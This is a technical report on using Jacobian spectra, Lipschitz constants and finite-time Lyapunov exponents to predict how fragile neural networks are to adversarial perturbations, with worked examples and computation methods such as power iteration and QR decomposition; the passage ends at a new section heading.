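# Measuring chaotic sensitivity in neural networks as a predictor of adversarial fragility

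## What sensitivity measures are and what they are meant to predict

Sensitivity measures describe how strongly a neural network's output responds to a small change in its input. Several come from chaos theory, the mathematics of systems such as the weather, in which a tiny initial difference grows into a large one. An image classifier with an excellent test score may change its answer after an alteration to the picture that no person would notice. Researchers borrowed these measures because detecting this weakness without having to attack the network would save a lot of work. Some researchers hope the measures will also identify networks that do badly on unfamiliar data, or language models that users can trick into harmful answers.

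### Layers, margins and Jacobians

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and passes every entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function $g$, the activation function:

$$x^{(\ell)} = g\left(W^{(\ell)}x^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,L.$$

The input $x^{(0)}$ might be the pixels of an image. Training sets the weights and biases. In a classifier, the final vector holds one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* at an input is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. If "cat" scores 5, "dog" scores 3 and every other class scores lower, the margin is 2.

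An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that such alterations exist for ordinary deep networks. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) defines them formally using a norm and a budget $\varepsilon$. An attack adds a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ and succeeds if the network's answer is then wrong. The network is robust at that input if every perturbation within the budget fails, which is a much stronger condition than the failure of the perturbations someone has tried.

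For very small perturbations the network acts almost like a linear map, and the matrix of that map is the *input-output Jacobian* $J(x)$, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. By the chain rule it is a product with one factor per layer,

$$J(x) = D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots D^{(2)}W^{(2)}D^{(1)}W^{(1)},$$

where each $D^{(\ell)}$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of $g$ at the values that this input produces in layer $\ell$. Feed a tiny ball of perturbations through $J$ and an ellipsoid comes out. The lengths of its semi-axes, relative to the radius of the ball, are the *singular values* of $J$. The largest, known as the operator norm, is the stretching factor in the worst direction. Most directions are nothing like the worst one. A classifier of 28-by-28-pixel digits has 784 inputs and ten scores, so at least 774 independent directions leave the scores unchanged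 to first order.

The Jacobian describes one point. The *Lipschitz constant* describes a region: it is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in it. The global constant takes the whole input space as the region, and a local constant takes a neighbourhood of one input. Together with the margin it yields a guarantee. To overturn an answer with margin $m$, an attacker must at least bring two scores level, and the shortest way to do that lowers one by $m/2$ and raises the other by $m/2$, a Euclidean distance of $m/\sqrt{2}$. If the Lipschitz constant is $K$, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ moves the output by at most $K\varepsilon$. So no perturbation shorter than

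$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

can change the answer. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) states this for a local constant, which has to cover the whole neighbourhood that the perturbation might reach. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 10 the safe distance is about 0.14. When the attacker's budget limits the largest change to any single pixel, and the constant uses the same measure of length, the formula becomes $m/2K$, according to *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024).

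Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that any exist. Bounds are usually large. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the standard global bound grows exponentially with depth and may be far too pessimistic about the network's behaviour near a given input. Local constants have a related weakness, because a large derivative describes the effect of infinitesimal changes and an attacker makes finite ones. In an experiment in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), pushing an input along the top singular direction disturbed the network more than pushing it in most other directions, but the ratio of output change to input change dropped quickly outside a small neighbourhood.

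### Chaos in an ordinary dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. Apply the rule again and again and the states form a trajectory. Start two trajectories a tiny distance $|\delta_0|$ apart, and in many systems the distance after $t$ steps is roughly

$$|\delta_t| \approx |\delta_0|\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

The growth rate $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. It is defined exactly by letting the starting distance shrink to zero, so that the linear approximation stays valid, and then letting time go to infinity. There is one exponent for each independent direction, and "the" Lyapunov exponent means the largest. Nearby trajectories separate exponentially if the largest exponent is positive and converge if it is negative.

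Even a very simple rule does this, such as doubling a number and dropping its whole part ($x \mapsto 2x \bmod 1$). Kent (2022) runs this rule from starting values of 0.37 and 0.38 in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*. The natural way to measure distance here is around a circle on which 0 and 1 are the same point, so 0.96 and 0.04 are only 0.08 apart.

| Step | From 0.37 | From 0.38 | Distance | 0.01 × 2^step |
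|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.28 |

The distance doubles at every step, so the exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The doubling stops after five steps because no two points on this circle can be more than 0.5 apart. From then on, the two trajectories are no more related than two picked at random.

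That ceiling is part of what makes the system chaotic. Without the "mod 1", the rule $x \mapsto 2x$ has the same exponent, but the points simply run off to infinity in order. Hunt and Ott (2015), in *Defining Chaos*, note that no definition of chaos is generally accepted, and use a similar case, a fixed point that repels its neighbours, to argue that a positive exponent cannot serve as a general one. They instead propose taking a bounded region and subtracting the rate at which trajectories leave it from the rate at which volumes inside it stretch. The two rates cancel for the repelling point, but under the doubling rule no trajectory leaves the circle, so $\ln 2$ remains. In this report, chaos therefore means exponential separation of nearby trajectories that stay within a bounded region.

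### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Translating a network into these terms takes little effort. Depth plays the part of time, the vector inside the network is the state, and a layer is the rule. In a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, the match is closer still, since one layer then has the form of one step in the simplest numerical scheme for solving a differential equation. The mathematics of small perturbations carries over too. In both settings a perturbation grows or shrinks through a product of derivative matrices, one per step, and Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, accordingly define

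$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{L}\ln \sigma_{1}(J(x)),$$

with $\sigma_1$ the largest singular value. This is the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* at the input $x$. (How to compute it for a network of realistic size is the subject of the next section.)

The exponent of a neural network is finite-time because the network has a fixed number of layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the depth of transformers, the networks behind language models, at between 6 and about 100 layers. The classical exponent is a limit as time goes to infinity, which removes the effect of almost every arbitrary choice, but a finite-time exponent still depends on those choices. For example, if pixel values are rescaled from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 and the first layer is adjusted to compensate, the network gives the same answers as before, but its largest singular value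 becomes 255 times larger and the exponent rises by $\ln(255)/L$. For $L = 18$ layers, that is an increase of 0.31 per layer. The finite-time exponent also varies from one input to the next, whereas the classical one is the same for almost every starting point of a well-mixed system.

Layers also differ from one another. The doubling rule is the same at every step, but each layer has its own weights and often its own width, so the number of coordinates can change between layers. Kent formally restores a fixed rule by making the layer number part of the state, but concedes that this has no practical bearing. The change does not allow growth measured over the first layers to serve as evidence about growth over the later ones, as a rule like doubling would.

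Unlike the atmosphere, a network is trained, and training comes close to optimising it for a particular sensitivity. Storm and colleagues trained networks of different depths on a two-dimensional problem and found that near the border between the classes the total stretching, $L\lambda$, levelled off as they added layers. A classifier has to turn the gap between neighbouring points of opposite classes into an output difference of about one, and once it does, training no longer pushes it to stretch further. Kent's measurements on residual networks fit this. Kent attacked photographs of food and measured the ratio of the change in output to the change in input, which was 781 for a network of 18 layers and 847 for one of 152. Converted to a rate per layer, these are 0.37 and 0.04. If the architecture fixed the rate at 0.37, as the doubling rule fixes it at $\ln 2$, the deeper network would have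 amplified perturbations by a factor of about $10^{24}$. Comparisons between networks of different depths should therefore use the total amplification $e^{\lambda L}$, since dividing by the number of layers can make equally sensitive networks look quite different.

Networks with random weights and very wide layers do come close to the classical theory. For such networks, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, derived a stretch factor $\chi$, the average growth of a perturbation's squared length across one layer. The corresponding exponent is half the logarithm of $\chi$, because $\chi$ measures squared length (*Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, 2026). The value $\chi = 1$ marks the "edge of chaos". Even here, Poole and colleagues speak only of "transient chaos",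 because the depth is finite. For a trained network, "chaotic" is best read as shorthand for "amplifies small changes strongly".

### The hypothesis and the main doubt

The strongest form of the hypothesis is that if a network amplifies small changes, then small changes can push an input over a decision boundary, the border in input space where the network's answer switches. Kent writes that when $e^{\lambda L}$ is very large, a small change to the input becomes an adversarial perturbation. Kuehn and Wöhrer call the largest finite-time exponent "a local indicator of adversarial vulnerability". A plausible mechanism is that a classifier must give different answers on the two sides of a boundary, so its output has to change a lot over a short distance somewhere between neighbouring inputs of different classes. Large exponents should then gather along the boundaries, and an input with a large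 exponent is probably close to one. Kuehn and Wöhrer see this pattern in two-dimensional examples, and Storm and colleagues see it in narrow networks. The pattern fades in the wide networks that Storm and colleagues trained, because the exponent becomes nearly the same everywhere.

One reason to doubt that amplification predicts adversarial fragility is that amplification alone does not show how far an input is from the decision boundary. If all of a classifier's scores are multiplied by ten, every singular value grows tenfold and the exponent rises at every input. The margins also grow tenfold, so no decision changes on clean or attacked inputs, and an attacker who needed a perturbation of length 0.14 still needs one of the same length.

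Training can also produce networks with very different exponents that classify almost identically. Kuehn and Wöhrer trained small neural ODEs, networks in which depth is a continuous variable, with a penalty on large exponents. When the penalty covered the full depth of one network, the exponents fell almost equally everywhere, but the classification map stayed nearly identical because the final linear layer, which their exponent leaves out, had adjusted to compensate. When the penalty covered only the early part of the dynamics, the zone of low confidence between the classes widened, which they count as a gain in robustness. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots, which is enough to show that such networks exist but gives only weak support for the gain in robustness.

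Direction also matters, because the top singular direction may raise the "cat" and "dog" scores together and leave the gap between them unchanged. The obvious remedy for these problems is to compare the margin with the gradient of the score gap, as a later section explains. Kent, though, would object to considering only distance to the boundary, and offers a hypothetical case. Under attacks of equal size, one model's class probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, while another's go from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. Only the second model changes its answer, but the first model's probabilities moved three times as far, and its initial confidence may have come only from overfitting. This is a fair objection to treating a changed answer as the only harm, but it does not help predict which answers will change.

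### What the measures might predict

The literature uses sensitivity measures to predict three outcomes, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the others. The success of small-perturbation attacks on classifiers is the natural target, because the attacker looks for the worst direction within a small distance, and the largest singular value measures sensitivity in the worst direction at an infinitesimal distance.

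Brittle generalization means good performance on familiar data that falls sharply on new or slightly shifted data. The Jacobian is less directly relevant here, because nobody is searching for the worst direction and a new photograph is not a small perturbation of an old one. Still, *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) mentions several works that tie Lipschitz constants to generalization as well as to robustness. Robustness calls for small amplification, but generalization may call for a different value. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) add a term to the training loss that pulls the largest exponent towards a chosen target, at the critical point between contraction and expansion, which implies that a network can also be too insensitive. They judge the result by test accuracy.

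A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. "Small change" has no obvious meaning here, because text is discrete and many jailbreaks rewrite the whole request. There is also no single pair of scores whose gap could serve as the margin, because compliance is a property of the whole answer. Farid distinguishes two kinds of time in a language model, the passage through the layers and the word-by-word production of text. A model could damp perturbations in one while amplifying them in the other.

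For any of these outcomes, a measure can be used to rank either inputs or networks. *Per-input* prediction identifies which inputs to a single network are fragile, while *per-model* prediction compares the overall fragility of several networks. In *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018) used Lyapunov exponents to detect individual images that had already been tampered with. They computed the exponents on the image itself, unrolled into a one-dimensional series, before it reached the network, so their result concerns traces of tampering in the pixels, not amplification by the network's layers. Kent objects to classifying inputs this way because an adversarial input is not necessarily a better starting point for further attack, and compares whole models instead.

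A measure that correctly ranks inputs within a network may not correctly rank different networks, and the reverse is also true. Suppose the inputs with the largest exponents in a network are the ones that flip most easily. If a copy of the network has all its scores multiplied by ten, the measure still ranks inputs correctly within each network, but it ranks the copy as far more fragile even though the two are equally robust. In a purely linear classifier, the Jacobian is the same at every input, so the exponent is too, although some inputs lie much closer to the boundary and are easier to flip. The two tasks also differ in how much data is available to test them. A test set supplies thousands of inputs to one network, all sharing its depth, units and final layer, while a comparison of models has one data point per model, and Kent's comparison of residual networks had only five.

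## Computing the Jacobian spectrum and Lyapunov exponents

Measuring sensitivity takes five steps: choose where in the network to start and stop, choose how to measure length, fix the inputs, compute the stretching, and combine the results from many inputs. Only the fourth step needs an algorithm, but the other four can change the answer just as much.

### Choosing the map, the norm and the inputs

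For an image classifier, the natural starting point for the derivative is the pixels, measured in the same units as the attacker's budget. Many image pipelines first subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, and the derivative should include that step. Text is discrete, so measurements on language models usually start from the embeddings, the vectors that the model converts its input into.

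The Jacobian is commonly taken of the last hidden layer, the class scores (logits), or the probabilities computed from the scores. Stopping at the last hidden layer leaves out the final linear layer, which determines which differences affect the answer. This is why the ridge of large exponents that Kuehn and Wöhrer plotted does not quite coincide with the decision boundary. Probabilities flatten out when the network is confident. With two classes whose scores differ by 10, the derivative of the probability with respect to that difference is 0.000045, against 0.25 when the scores are tied. A Jacobian of the probabilities is therefore close to zero at almost any input the network classifies confidently, even if the scores are very sensitive. The scores are usually the best choice. Adding the same amount to every score changes no probability, so it makes sense to subtract the mean score before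 differentiating.

The default measure of length is the Euclidean norm. Mean-field theory instead divides this norm by the square root of the number of coordinates, because Euclidean lengths become infinite in infinitely wide layers. The two norms give different gains when the width changes. If a layer copies each input into four outputs, the Euclidean length of a perturbation doubles because it is spread over four times as many coordinates, but its per-dimension length stays the same. Going from $n_0$ coordinates to $n_L$ makes the per-dimension gain $\sqrt{n_0/n_L}$ times the Euclidean gain. For a network that maps small colour images with 3,072 pixel values to ten scores, that factor is 17.5.

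This factor depends only on the input and output widths. If all the networks in a comparison have the same input pixels and the same ten output scores, their ranking is the same under both norms, however wide their hidden layers are. The choice of norm matters for measurements on single layers and for those that stop at a hidden layer. For predicting attacks, the input norm should match the norm that limits the attacker's perturbation.

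The network should be in inference mode, with dropout and other random elements switched off and batch normalization using its stored averages. Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* that in training mode, batch normalization makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, which adds unwanted derivatives of one image's output with respect to another image. They needed the Jacobian during training, so they froze the batch's mean and variance while computing it. All the networks being compared should also get the same inputs.

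### Why layer norms cannot simply be multiplied

It is tempting to measure each layer separately and multiply the results. Take a layer $A$ that stretches the horizontal axis by 2 and shrinks the vertical axis by half, and let $R$ be a rotation by 90 degrees:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad AA=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix},\qquad ARA=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

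Two such layers in a row stretch the horizontal axis by 4, so the exponent is $\ln(4)/2 = 0.693$. With the rotation between them, the first layer stretches a horizontal perturbation, the rotation turns it upright, and the second layer shrinks it back. The total stretch is 1 in every direction, so the exponent is 0. The product of the layer norms is 4 in both cases.

The gap grows quickly with depth. In a linear network of 18 very wide layers of equal width, with random weights scaled so that a typical perturbation keeps its length, each layer has a norm of 2, so the product of the norms is $2^{18}$, about 262,000. By random-matrix theory, the largest singular value of the whole network is $\sqrt{(L+1)^{L+1}/L^{L}}$ for $L$ layers, which is about 7 here.

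Trained language models also show little alignment between neighbouring layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They compared the 64 directions in which each layer's output is strongest with the 64 to which the next layer responds most. The overlap was at or near 0.016, the value expected by chance for 64 directions out of 4,096. In Pythia, a family of small language models, Farid found that training made each layer stretch perturbations more, while the stretched directions of consecutive layers became less aligned. A rise in the norms of the layer Jacobians during training is therefore weak evidence that the network as a whole has become more sensitive.

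Johansson and colleagues make the same objection to earlier training methods that penalize the norm of each weight matrix. The product of those norms is only an upper bound on the norm of the complete Jacobian, and reducing it may restrict the network more than necessary. They instead estimate the Jacobian's norm by power iteration.

### Power iteration

For a network with few outputs, one can compute the whole Jacobian. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients in training, yields one row of the Jacobian per backward pass, so a ten-class classifier needs ten passes. A standard routine then computes all the singular values.

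This becomes impractical when the output is large. In *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020), which covers tasks such as image reconstruction, the Jacobians of a convolutional network took up 16 gigabytes for ten samples. For a language model reading 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the Jacobian from one layer to another would have about 17 trillion entries, or 67 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. *Chaos in reason* (2026) avoids this by computing Jacobians locally, one sub-block of the transformer at a time. This helps locate stretching, but the results cannot be multiplied together, for the reason given above.

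Power iteration finds the largest singular value without storing the Jacobian. It uses two operations, each of which takes about as much compute as a few runs of the network. The *Jacobian-vector product* $Jv$ is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves in direction $v$. The *vector-Jacobian product* $J^{\top}u$ is the result of a backward pass that starts from the vector $u$.

1. Draw a random vector $v$ of length 1 at the start point.
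2. Compute $u = Jv$. The length of $u$ is the current estimate of $\sigma_1$.
3. Compute $w = J^{\top}u$ and replace $v$ by $w/|w|$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops rising.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along the $i$-th singular direction by $\sigma_i^2$, so the part along the top direction eventually outgrows the rest. If a library offers only backward passes, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) points out that they can also supply $Jv$, because $J^{\top}u$ is linear in $u$ and differentiating $v^{\top}J^{\top}u$ with respect to $u$ gives $Jv$. *Robust learning with implicit residual networks* (2019) merges steps 2 and 3 by taking the gradient of $\tfrac12|Jv|^2$ with respect to $v$, which equals $J^{\top}Jv$.

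The estimate cannot exceed the true value, because no unit vector grows by more than $\sigma_1$, so an unfinished run always underestimates the network's sensitivity. Suppose a map with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs has one singular value of 10 and all the others equal to 5. From a typical random start, the successive estimates are 5.00, 5.04, 5.55, 8.24, 9.83 and 9.99. A program that stops once the estimate changes by less than 1% will stop at 5.04, about half the true value. Johansson and colleagues found a single round accurate enough for a training penalty, but a measurement should use more rounds and several random starts. The risk of stopping too early is smaller when the outputs are ten class scores, because the Jacobian then has at most ten nonzero singular values.

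When singular values are closely spaced, the estimated value may be nearly right long before the estimated direction converges, which matters if the direction will be used, for example, to build a perturbation. Farid found a related problem in the curvature of a small transformer's training loss. The top eigenvalues formed a cluster that reordered at every training step, and power iteration could underestimate the largest.

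Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, recommend replacing power iteration with the Lanczos algorithm, which combines the vectors from all rounds instead of keeping only the latest. Most of its computation is still the same two products, but it generally converges much faster, which is a good reason to prefer it. They also warn that power iteration may fail to converge for some matrices, but this is a minor concern here because $J^{\top}J$ has no negative eigenvalues and the estimate of $\sigma_1$ converges from almost any start. *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses another option, a randomized singular value decomposition, for convolutional networks, computing five candidate singular values and keeping the largest.

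The eigenvalues of $J^{\top}J$ are the squares of the singular values of $J$, so an exponent computed from them needs a factor of one half, which is easy to forget. Kuehn and Wöhrer define the exponent correctly, but a later formula in the same paper omits this factor and gives exponents that are twice the correct value.

### Random directions and the worst direction

A cheaper measurement adds random noise to the input and records how much the output moves. The result answers a different question. A random unit vector spreads its squared length about evenly over all $n$ input directions, so the average squared output change is

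$$\mathbb{E}\,|Jv|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 .$$

If a Jacobian in 3,072 dimensions has one singular value of 10 and the rest are zero, an attacker who finds the top direction can change the output by 10 per unit of input. A random unit perturbation typically changes it by $10/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.18$, which is 55 times less. A network whose 3,072 singular values all equal 0.18 would respond just as strongly to noise, but an attacker could change its output by at most 0.18 per unit of input. Measuring the response to noise therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, although the first is 55 times more sensitive in the worst case.

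The square root of $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ is the *Frobenius norm*. Cui and colleagues note that it lies between $\sigma_1$ and $\sqrt{r}\,\sigma_1$, where $r$ is the rank of the matrix, the number of nonzero singular values. With ten class scores, $r$ is at most 10, so the Frobenius norm overstates the worst case, $\sigma_1$, by a factor of at most 3.2 and is a reasonable substitute. For the Jacobian between two layers of width 4,096, the factor can reach 64.

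A quick way to estimate the squared Frobenius norm is to run a backward pass from each of several random vectors at the output and average the squared lengths of the results. Cui and colleagues object that these estimates are very noisy. If the vectors are Gaussian and the Jacobian's only nonzero singular value is 10, the squared norm is 100 and a single estimate has a standard deviation of 141, so reducing the standard error to 10% takes about 200 backward passes. Computing all ten rows of the Jacobian would take only ten passes and give the exact norm.

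Trained language models concentrate stretching in a small fraction of the available directions. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layer Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B together and found an *effective rank* of 6.7 out of 4,096. Effective rank is roughly the number of equally strong directions that would spread the squared stretching as widely. If seven equally strong directions carried all the stretching, a random perturbation would grow about 24 times less than the worst one. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it. Noise tests may therefore underestimate worst-case growth more in a trained model than in the same model before training.

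### Eigenvalues and transient growth

Some works report the *spectral radius* instead of the operator norm. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. It is defined only for square matrices, so a Jacobian from 3,072 pixels to ten scores does not have one.

For *normal* matrices, those that commute with their transpose, the eigenvectors are perpendicular and the spectral radius equals the operator norm. For other matrices the two can be far apart. Consider the shear

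$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&5\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, which suggests that perturbations shrink by 10% per layer. But the operator norm is 5.16, because the matrix adds five times the second coordinate to the first. If every layer has this Jacobian, a perturbation in the second coordinate keeps feeding the first while both slowly decay:

| Layers | Shrinkage suggested by the eigenvalues | Actual largest stretch | Finite-time exponent |
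|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.16 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9.07 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 16.4 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 19.4 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 13.5 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1.43 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.015 | −0.042 |

This temporary amplification is called *transient growth*. The exponent tends to $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$ as the number of layers goes to infinity, but the largest stretch stays above 1 up to the 54th layer. Many networks are shallower than that, so their eigenvalues describe a limit that the perturbation never reaches. An attacker benefits from any growth that remains at the last layer.

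Trained transformers are also strongly non-normal. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this with the Henrici departure, which is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 when the eigenvalues account for almost none of the matrix's Frobenius norm. The shear above has a departure of 0.97. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones. When they kept each layer's eigenvalues and scaled only the non-normal part from zero to its trained strength, the Frobenius norm of the whole product rose by several orders of magnitude. Judging these models' sensitivity by their eigenvalues would therefore miss most of the amplification.

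Works that use the spectral radius usually rely on random-matrix theory. For a large random matrix, the spectral radius is approximately the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the dimension, and *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2019) uses this to estimate an exponent from the geometric mean of Jacobian norms. This estimate assumes that the Jacobians are random and independent, but the paper notes that in trained networks they are not.

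### The QR method for the whole spectrum

The largest singular value of the Jacobian measures how much the worst perturbation grows, and the rest of the spectrum shows how many other directions grow nearly as much. Researchers in dynamical systems usually compute the full Lyapunov spectrum by repeated QR decomposition. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt et al., 2020) explains the exponents in terms of volumes. The length of a small perturbation grows at the rate $\lambda_1$, the area spanned by two perturbations grows at $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, and so on, so subtracting successive rates gives the individual exponents.

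1. Start with $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $Q$.
2. Multiply $Q$ by the Jacobian of the next layer, which takes $k$ Jacobian-vector products.
3. Factor the result into a new $Q$ with perpendicular unit columns and an upper-triangular matrix $R$ with a positive diagonal.
4. Add $\ln R_{ii}$ to the $i$-th running total.
5. After the last layer, divide each total by the number of layers.

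Without step 3, all the vectors would turn towards the fastest-growing direction until rounding errors made them indistinguishable. The decomposition takes on the order of $Nk^2$ operations for $N$ coordinates, and *Gradient Flossing* (Engelken, 2023) identifies it as the computational bottleneck. It doesn't have to be done after every step, only often enough to keep the vectors well separated.

Engelken and Vogt et al. both studied recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step and can run as long as the input sequence lasts. In one example from Vogt et al., the exponents had nearly stopped changing after 100 steps. Averaging the exponents over ten input sequences took about 4% as long as training the network.

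The method can fail badly on a feed-forward network, which may have only 18 layers. For the shear, with the coordinate axes as the starting vectors, the matrix is already upper triangular, so every decomposition gives 0.9 twice and both exponents are −0.105 at any depth. That is the correct limit, but after ten layers the true largest stretch is 19.4. Kuehn and Wöhrer warn generally that the choice of starting vectors can change finite-time exponents considerably.

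The remedy is to keep the matrices $R$ and multiply them together. If the starting vectors span the whole input space, the product $R^{(L)}\cdots R^{(1)}$ has the same singular values as the full Jacobian. If they span only part of it, one can first pass them forwards and backwards through the network a few times, as in power iteration, to align them with the top singular directions.

Some layers erase a direction completely, often because the ReLU activation function sets negative values to zero. The corresponding $R_{ii}$ is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so it is better to count these directions separately than to include them in the average.

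### The Benettin procedure

The third method needs no derivatives. It sends two nearby states through the network and compares them after every layer. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* applies it to random networks in these steps:

1. Take the state $z$ at some layer and add a small perturbation $\delta z$ of length $\varepsilon$.
2. Pass both $z$ and $z+\delta z$ through the next layer and subtract the results to get the new perturbation.
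3. Record the logarithm of the new length divided by the old one.
4. Shrink or stretch the perturbation back to length $\varepsilon$, keeping its direction, and go on to the next layer.
5. Discard the first five layers and average the logarithms over the remaining layers and over a batch of inputs.

Rescaling keeps the perturbation small enough for the linear approximation to hold and prevents it from overflowing or vanishing. The method takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The main difficulty is choosing $\varepsilon$. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so if the perturbation changes an entry of that size by $10^{-6}$, rounding can distort the change by several percent. With much larger perturbations, the curvature of the activation function makes the linear approximation inaccurate. Replacing the subtraction with a Jacobian-vector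 product at each layer removes the need to choose $\varepsilon$.

Step 5 is harmless in a random network, where every layer has the same statistics and the perturbation only needs time to turn towards the growing directions. In a trained classifier with 18 layers, it would discard more than a quarter of the network, including the layers nearest the input, which is what an attacker perturbs. Even if those layers are kept, the Benettin procedure at finite depth measures the growth of one random perturbation (0.18 in the earlier example) and not the worst-case growth (10).

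The rescaling procedure is more useful when combined with power iteration, which finds the top singular direction of the whole network. If the initial perturbation points along that direction, the recorded logarithms add up to $\ln\sigma_1$ and show at which layers the perturbation grows. Because of the rescaling, the procedure still describes infinitesimal changes, whereas Kent's ratio of output change to input change leaves the perturbation at its full size.

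### Combining inputs, checking precision and reporting

Per-input prediction uses each input's value separately. Comparing networks requires combining these values, and the result can depend on how they are combined. Suppose nine inputs have a largest singular value of 0.5 and a tenth has 512. The average logarithm is exactly zero, as it would be for a network at the edge of chaos, while the ordinary average is 51.7 and the maximum is 512. Storm and colleagues note that in random networks the average exponent may be zero even though some inputs have large positive exponents.

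Averaging logarithms describes the typical input and keeps a few extreme values from dominating. The maximum describes the worst input, but it tends to rise with the number of inputs, so it is comparable only between samples of the same size. A median and a high percentile, such as the 95th, together describe typical and near-worst inputs. Averaging the Jacobian matrices before taking singular values is usually a mistake, because two inputs' Jacobians can cancel, as $J$ and $-J$ do.

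Numerical precision affects small singular values far more than large ones. With 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven digits, any singular value below a ten-millionth of the largest is mostly rounding error. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that a single layer's largest singular value was about a million times its smallest. The ratio of largest to smallest can be far greater for a product of layers. Engelken found that it grew exponentially with the number of steps in a recurrent network, and used 256-bit arithmetic to measure it. Language models often run in a 16-bit format with only two or three digits, so it is safer to convert the weights to 32 bits before measuring. Repeating the measurement in 64 bits on a few inputs then shows whether the largest singular value changes with the added precision.

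Several quick checks catch programming errors. The code should reproduce the known answers for the two stretching layers and the shear. For random $u$ and $v$, the dot product of $u$ with $Jv$ must equal that of $J^{\top}u$ with $v$. On a small network, one can compare the estimate with the full Jacobian, as *Model-Aware Regularization* did for a four-layer network with 784 inputs and outputs. Moving a real input a short distance along the top direction should change the output by about $\sigma_1$ times that distance.

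A published result should give the largest singular value as well as the exponent, because the exponent depends on the number of layers, which people count differently. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* divides the logarithm of this singular value by the number of modules in each of 80 image classifiers, and therefore also analyses the singular values on their own. A singular value of 1,000 gives an exponent of 0.38 for a network of 18 layers, but 0.12 if counting activation functions and normalization layers brings the total to 60.

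A complete description takes only a few lines. With invented figures, it might read: "We computed the largest singular value of the Jacobian of the map from pixels (scaled 0 to 1) to the ten mean-centred class scores, using the Euclidean norm at both ends, inference mode and 32-bit arithmetic. We ran 50 rounds of power iteration from each of five random starts and kept the largest result. Over the first 1,000 test images, the median was 12 and the 95th percentile was 41. We used 18 weight layers to compute the exponents." The weights, the code and the individual values for all 1,000 images would let others repeat the measurement exactly, and try a different norm or average without starting again.

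## How normalization layers change what the measures mean

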